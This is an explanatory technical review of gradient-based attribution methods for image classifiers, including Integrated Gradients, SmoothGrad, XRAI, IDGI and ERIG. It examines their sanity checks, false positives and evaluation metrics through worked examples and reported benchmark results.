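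When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It didn't fall further because both maps multiply the gradients by the same pixel values. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit image had an average correlation of 0.424. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero as they randomized the network, but this wasn't visible in their pictures because they stretched the scores in each one to the full range of brightness.

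They tested only IG, and only on handwritten digits, and said that their reply did not show that IG is trustworthy. Their argument about black pixels is also weaker for ordinary photographs, which have far fewer of them.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) extended the experiment to Inception-v3 and ImageNet photographs. The correlation between signed IG scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, but the correlation between absolute scores stayed high. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after they randomized several blocks of layers.

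"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test on networks trained with randomly shuffled labels. The signs of the IG scores changed, but the map still showed the shape of the digit. The paper warns that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

By then, the two sides largely agreed on the measurements but disagreed about what the pictures can show. Sundararajan and Taly blamed the loss of signs and called for more careful displays. Adebayo and colleagues argued that details such as the sum of the scores would not change how people perceive a map.

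In a linear model with a black baseline, IG multiplies each pixel's value by its weight, so even with random weights the map is a noisy copy of the photograph that keeps its outline. (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* mistakenly adds a factor of ½ to this formula, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A speckled bird on an absolute-value map is therefore not evidence that the network learned to recognize birds.

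Similar maps for a trained and an untrained network don't prove that an attribution method is insensitive to the network's weights. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise over digit images, with brightness that encoded the class. They trained one network to classify these images with over 99% accuracy and gave another random weights, yet expected gradients produced similar maps for both. The scattered pixels were useful for classification, so the trained network's diffuse map was right.

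## Do methods with cleaner maps make fewer false positives?

A map can look cleaner because the method no longer gives scores to pixels that don't affect the model's output, or only because it averages, merges or flattens the scores. In the re-test by Myana and colleagues, Guided IG produced less noisy maps than IG but usually ranked the pixels less accurately. Other methods keep IG's path but combine the gradients differently.

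### SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient of one pixel between two photographs that look identical to a person. The network classified every image in between correctly, yet the gradient fluctuated sharply. They suspected that such fluctuations cause the noise in gradient maps, and proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph:

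$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Here M is the map from any gradient-based method, n is the number of copies, and εₖ is random noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Averaging can remove rapid swings in the gradient. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) swings between −9 and 11, although the sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01. Over many noisy copies of x with a σ of 0.1, the average gradient approaches 1, the overall slope. With 50 copies, the average is typically still off by about 1.

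SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, so it can remove only gradient noise that differs between the copies. In a linear model, every copy has the same gradient, so averaging leaves a scattered gradient map unchanged. A suppressor pixel also keeps its gradient, because the model subtracts the pixel's value in every copy.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, since they had no ground truth. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of IG or plain gradients, and adding SmoothGrad to IG also improved IG's maps. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case a cleaner map would be less accurate.

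Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, object that a network doesn't process noisy copies of an image the way it processes natural photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images with added noise and altered brightness, and the maps from both SmoothGrad and IG got worse. Smilkov and colleagues, however, had found that training with noise made maps more coherent. Both groups judged the maps by eye, and only Luo and colleagues also changed the brightness, so the results don't show whether training with noise helps.

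Luo and colleagues propose dropping 60% to 80% of the pixels at random instead of adding noise. Their method scored higher than SmoothGrad and IG on the mutual information between the map and the photograph, a measure of how much the map reveals about the photograph. A copy of the photograph would get the highest possible score, so this score doesn't test for false positives.

### XRAI sums scores over regions

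XRAI, which Kapishnikov and others introduced in 2019, starts from IG's pixel scores. It divides the image into regions of similar colour and texture at several scales, averages the signed scores in each region, and builds the map from the regions with the highest averages. Kapishnikov and others reported that XRAI performed better than other attribution methods on ImageNet.

Summing the scores within a region removes those that offset each other, like the random background scores in the earlier example, but a background region with consistently positive scores still appears on the map.

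Merging pixels into regions can also create false positives. If the network uses only a bird's beak, and the beak and head form one region, every pixel of the head gets the beak's rank. Merging can hide real evidence too. If a lesion has positive attributions at its rim and negative ones inside, they may sum to nearly zero even if the network responds strongly to the lesion's edge.

### Dividing each output change among the pixels

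Other methods change how each step of the path contributes to the scores. Let δₖ be the change in output at step k. A method of this kind divides δₖ among the pixels by weights that add up to 1, and then sums over the steps:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_{k,i}\,\delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = F\big(x^{(k)}\big) - F\big(x^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad \sum_i w_{k,i} = 1$$

With small steps, IG also has this form, and its weights are

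$$w_{k,i} = \frac{g_{k,i}\,\Delta x_i}{\sum_j g_{k,j}\,\Delta x_j}$$

where g is the gradient and Δx is a pixel's change in value during the step. These weights can be negative, and they can be very large when the contributions in the denominator nearly cancel. For example, if two pixels have gradients of 10 and −9 and rise by the same amount, their weights are 10 and −9.

If no weight is negative, every score at a step has the same sign as the output change δₖ. The absolute scores for the step then add up to |δₖ|, so scores within a step cannot cancel. If the output also never falls along the path, no final score is negative and the cancellation ratio is 1.

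This holds for any non-negative weights, even random ones, so it doesn't show that a method has found the right pixels.

Non-negative weights can still help on the saturated part of the path. On Inception-v3, Miglani and colleagues found that the part of the path after the output had made 90% of its change contributed 2.54 times as much absolute attribution as the part before. If the weights were non-negative and the output never fell, the later part would contribute only 10% of the total.

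### IDGI squares the gradients

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, make each pixel's weight proportional to its squared gradient:

$$w_{k,i} = \frac{g_{k,i}^2}{\sum_j g_{k,j}^2}$$

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) can use the path of IG, Guided IG or Blur IG. For gradients of 10 and −9, its weights are 0.55 and 0.45.

Yang and colleagues justify the formula by splitting each step into movement along the gradient and movement at right angles to it. Only movement along the gradient changes the output, so they call the rest noise and discard its contributions. Those contributions sum to zero over all pixels, but they can contain evidence about individual pixels.

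The model F = 2x₁ − x₂, with both pixels going from 0 to 1, shows what IDGI discards. The step (1, 1) splits into (0.4, −0.2) along the gradient and (0.6, 1.2) at right angles to it. The first part gives the pixels scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 1.2 and −1.2. IG adds these to get 2 and −1, while IDGI keeps only 0.8 and 0.2. The second pixel counts against the class, but IDGI gives it a positive score because the part of the step along the gradient lowers x₂, while the full step raises it.

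IDGI can also give a nonzero score to a pixel that never changes. Let F = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ going from 0 to 1 and x₂ staying at 0. The first pixel causes the whole change in output, but IDGI gives each pixel 0.5. Black pixels can therefore get nonzero scores with a black baseline. This could help with black objects, but it also puts false positives on a black background.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI breaks linearity. IDGI keeps the dummy property, because a pixel whose gradient is always zero gets zero weight at every step.

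IDGI was tested on 11 networks, with all the ImageNet validation photographs each network classified correctly (33,000 to 39,000 per network). It improved IG, Guided IG and Blur IG in every comparison. On Inception-v3, it raised IG's insertion score from 0.348 to 0.478, and the probability that a pixel inside the marked region outranks one outside from 0.679 to 0.811.

### A reproduction of IDGI

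In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) repeated the tests on ten of the networks with 128 steps, writing much of the evaluation code themselves. IDGI raised IG's insertion score on all ten. But it slightly lowered Blur IG's insertion score on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, for example from 0.430 to 0.423 on ResNet101V2. On ResNet152V2, it lowered IG's score in one version of the accuracy-curve test from 0.352 to 0.345. The networks where IDGI lowered a score all have skip connections, but Singhi and Kumari could not show why that would matter.

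The reproduction supports most of the claimed improvement in ranking, but its scores differ widely from those in the original paper. For example, IG's insertion score on Inception-v3 was 0.135, compared with 0.348 in the original. Singhi and Kumari did not repeat the comparison with marked regions because the original paper does not specify which version of the annotations it used.

They also found that IDGI depends more on the number of steps than IG does. On DenseNet169, going from 32 to 128 steps raised IDGI's insertion score from 0.268 to 0.388, but IG's only from 0.125 to 0.130. A completeness check can't reveal this dependence, because IDGI divides the measured change in output among the pixels at every step. Its scores therefore have the correct total even with a single step.

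### ERIG adds a softmax

Myana and colleagues' method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), puts the squared gradients through a softmax:

$$w_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\big(g_{k,i}^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(g_{k,j}^2/\tau\big)}$$

The formula comes from choosing the most even weights possible while keeping the weighted average of the squared gradients above a set level. The temperature τ controls how even the weights are, from nearly all the weight on the pixel with the largest gradient when τ is very small to nearly equal weights when it is very large. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that 3 worked well on several networks.

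Like IDGI, ERIG loses evidence against the class. For F = 2x₁ − x₂ with τ = 3, it gives x₁ a score of 0.73 and x₂ a score of 0.27, although x₂ lowers the output. Myana and colleagues point out that ERIG scores can be negative, but this happens only if the output falls somewhere along the path.

ERIG also breaks the dummy property. The exponential of zero is 1, so a pixel with a gradient of zero still gets a positive weight. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, ERIG gives x₁ a score of 0.58 and the unused x₂ a score of 0.42. In a 224-by-224 image where F depends on only one pixel, with a gradient of 1, the 50,175 unused pixels together get more than 99.99% of the attribution. Attribution to unused pixels is a false positive in the strictest sense, and IG cannot produce it.

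A picture of the map can hide false positives. The unused pixels all have the same score, so rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 turns them black. The ranking is correct in this example, but the scores don't measure how much each pixel contributed.

Something similar happens whenever the squared gradients are much smaller than τ. The exponential is then nearly linear, and for N pixels the scores are approximately

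$$A_i \approx \frac{F(x) - F(x')}{N} + \frac{1}{N\tau}\sum_k \delta_k\left(g_{k,i}^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j g_{k,j}^2\right)$$

The first term gives every pixel an equal share, and only the second distinguishes between pixels. When τ is 3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets 0.3% more weight than one with a gradient of zero. Raising τ shrinks these differences without changing their order.

### Similar rankings but very different noise scores

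Myana and colleagues compared the methods on six networks, and the table shows their results for ResNet101. SmoothGrad here averages plain gradients. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that a thresholded map correctly labels as inside or outside the object.

| | IG | SmoothGrad | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.395 | 0.183 | 0.492 | 0.489 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.388 | 0.514 | 0.321 | 0.327 |
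| Overlap with object mask (high is good) | 0.078 | 0.129 | 0.021 | 0.162 |
| Pixel accuracy (high is good) | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.632 | 0.658 |
| Noise score (high means less noise) | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Change under small alterations (low is good) | 0.687 | 0.139 | 0.010 | 0.00009 |
| The same, relative to the map's size | 30.3 | 102.3 | 18.7 | 1.07 |

ERIG and IDGI score almost the same on insertion and deletion, and both do clearly better than IG. Across all six networks, and with the accuracy curve included, ERIG leads the best rival by only 0.44% on average. Because ERIG and IDGI both rely on squared gradients and output changes, we would expect them to rank the pixels similarly.

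SmoothGrad has less noise and more overlap than IG on all six networks, but does worse on insertion and deletion. Its maps look better but are a poorer guide to which pixels affect the output. This may be partly because IG multiplies its averaged gradients by each pixel's change from the baseline, and SmoothGrad by itself does not.

### What the noise score measures

The noise score comes from a standard method for estimating the noise in a photograph. It passes a small filter over the map to pick out differences between neighbouring pixels:

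$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{noise score} = -\log_{10}\sigma^2$$

Here σ² is the average squared response of the filter, divided by 36. If every pixel has the same score, the response is zero and the noise score is infinite. A map can therefore get the best possible noise score without showing which pixels matter. Random horizontal stripes also get an infinite score, because the filter cancels any pattern that varies only from row to row.

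The score also depends on the size of the attributions. Dividing every value in a map by 10 raises the score by 2, although the picture stays the same after rescaling. ERIG scores 10.2 higher than IG on ResNet101, and dividing every value in IG's map by about 130,000 would close that gap.

ERIG's raw map appears almost flat. Its noise score of 16.8 corresponds to a σ of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the output is a probability that rises by about 1, dividing that rise equally among the 50,176 pixels gives each one 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 5,000 times σ. The differences between pixels become visible only after rescaling.

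Myana and colleagues warn that low noise doesn't guarantee a faithful map. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the noise score isn't normalized for scale. Across methods and networks, its rank correlation with the two stability measures that depend on scale is 0.91 to 0.93. Its correlation with the relative measure is 0.52 to 0.55, and falls to about 0.2 when they leave out ERIG. The noise score therefore appears to reflect the size of the attribution scores as well as their noise.

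### How much more stable is ERIG?

On ResNet101, small alterations to the photograph change ERIG's map about 8,000 times less than IG's in absolute terms. Most of that difference comes from ERIG's smaller scores. Relative to the size of the map and of the alteration, ERIG's map still changes about 28 times less.

The relative measure also favours flat maps. A map that gave every pixel an equal share of the output change would vary only as much as that change did, even if the gradients were erratic. ERIG's equal share makes the map larger, so a given change in the informative part produces a smaller relative change.

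The temperature has the same effect in the theory. Myana and colleagues split the change in the map into a part from the model's output and a part from the weights. Their bound on the second part is proportional to 1/τ, so it approaches zero as τ grows and the weights become equal. They note that the theorem doesn't determine which τ is best.

In further tests, Myana and colleagues searched for the alterations that would change each map most while leaving the prediction the same. ERIG remained much more stable than IG on ResNet101, with a relative score of 1.03 against IG's 117 (lower is more stable). But on a vision transformer fine-tuned on photographs of pets, ERIG was about 95 times as stable as IG in absolute terms, while IG was about 2.5 times as stable as ERIG in relative terms.

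The reproduction of IDGI has a similar weakness. Singhi and Kumari found that compressing photographs as JPEG files changed IDGI's maps far less than IG's, as measured by mean squared difference. This measure is not normalized either, and IDGI's scores tend to be smaller because they can't offset each other within a step.

### More overlap does not mean fewer false positives

On ResNet101, ERIG's overlap is 0.162, twice IG's and nearly eight times IDGI's. Myana and colleagues average the overlap over 19 fixed thresholds on the rescaled map, from 0.05 to 0.95. This averaging penalizes maps with only a few very bright pixels. Yang and colleagues instead used the best threshold for each image when comparing maps to marked regions, and IDGI did better than IG on every network.

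Taking the square root of every value in a rescaled map shows how much the fixed thresholds matter. The pixels stay in the same order, so insertion and deletion scores don't change. But a pixel with a brightness of 0.01, which passed no threshold before, now has a brightness of 0.1 and passes the lowest one. More of the image counts as highlighted, although the map contains no new information.

The pixel accuracies help to distinguish how much a map highlights from whether it highlights the right pixels. IDGI highlights almost nothing, so its accuracy of 0.632 is close to the share of the image outside the object. The object must therefore fill about 37% of a typical image. For an object of this size, a map of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average overlap of about 0.25, higher than any method in the table, but a pixel accuracy of only 0.5.

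ERIG has the highest pixel accuracy in the table, so its highlighted pixels are not random. But treating the averages as a single typical photograph gives a rough estimate that IG highlights about 5% of the image and ERIG about 10%, with roughly 60% of the highlighted pixels on the object for both methods. This suggests that ERIG's larger overlap comes mainly from highlighting more pixels, not from a lower rate of false positives.

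A signed version of ERIG has the same problem. It multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient, which lets positive and negative contributions cancel again. On ResNet101, overlap rises from 0.162 to 0.251, but insertion falls from 0.489 to 0.311 and deletion worsens from 0.327 to 0.700. Myana and colleagues suggest that background scores cancel because their gradients change direction along the path, while gradients on the object are more consistent. But pixel accuracy falls to 0.524, so overlap and pixel accuracy are both close to those of a random map.

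### Counting false positives directly

Myana and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds assembled from separate parts. A part counts as ignored by the network if removing that part alone changes the logit by less than 5%. A map marks a part as important if the part's summed score exceeds a set share of the total. The table shows the average percentage of ignored parts that each method marked as important, calculated from the published scores.

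| | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 19.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 20.5% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| Guided IG | 20.1% | 16.0% | 15.9% |
| Blur IG | 30.1% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| IDGI | 21.2% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| ERIG | 12.8% | 2.2% | 7.6% |

Only ERIG has fewer false positives than IG. The other four methods have more on all three networks, even though their maps have less noise than IG's on most of the ImageNet networks. IDGI is the clearest example of a method that ranks parts of the image better than IG but has more false positives, because it also beats IG when the test removes all the parts a map marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes.

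ERIG's advantage is modest on VGG16 and the transformer. The benchmark adds up scores over whole parts, so it can't detect scattered pixels whose scores cancel within a part. It chooses the threshold automatically to balance finding the important parts against avoiding the ignored ones. Removing parts one at a time can also make a part look unimportant when another part can replace it.

The maps also show only imperfectly how much each part matters. On ResNet-50, the rank correlation between a part's score and the drop in the logit when that part is removed averages only 0.22 for ERIG and 0.18 for IG.

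ERIG's FunnyBirds result is the best evidence that one of these methods reduces false positives, but it applies only to parts of artificial birds. By the strict definition, ERIG also adds false positives that IG doesn't have. The insertion and deletion results are evidence that both ERIG and IDGI rank pixels better. ERIG's much larger leads in noise and absolute stability show mainly that its maps are flatter.
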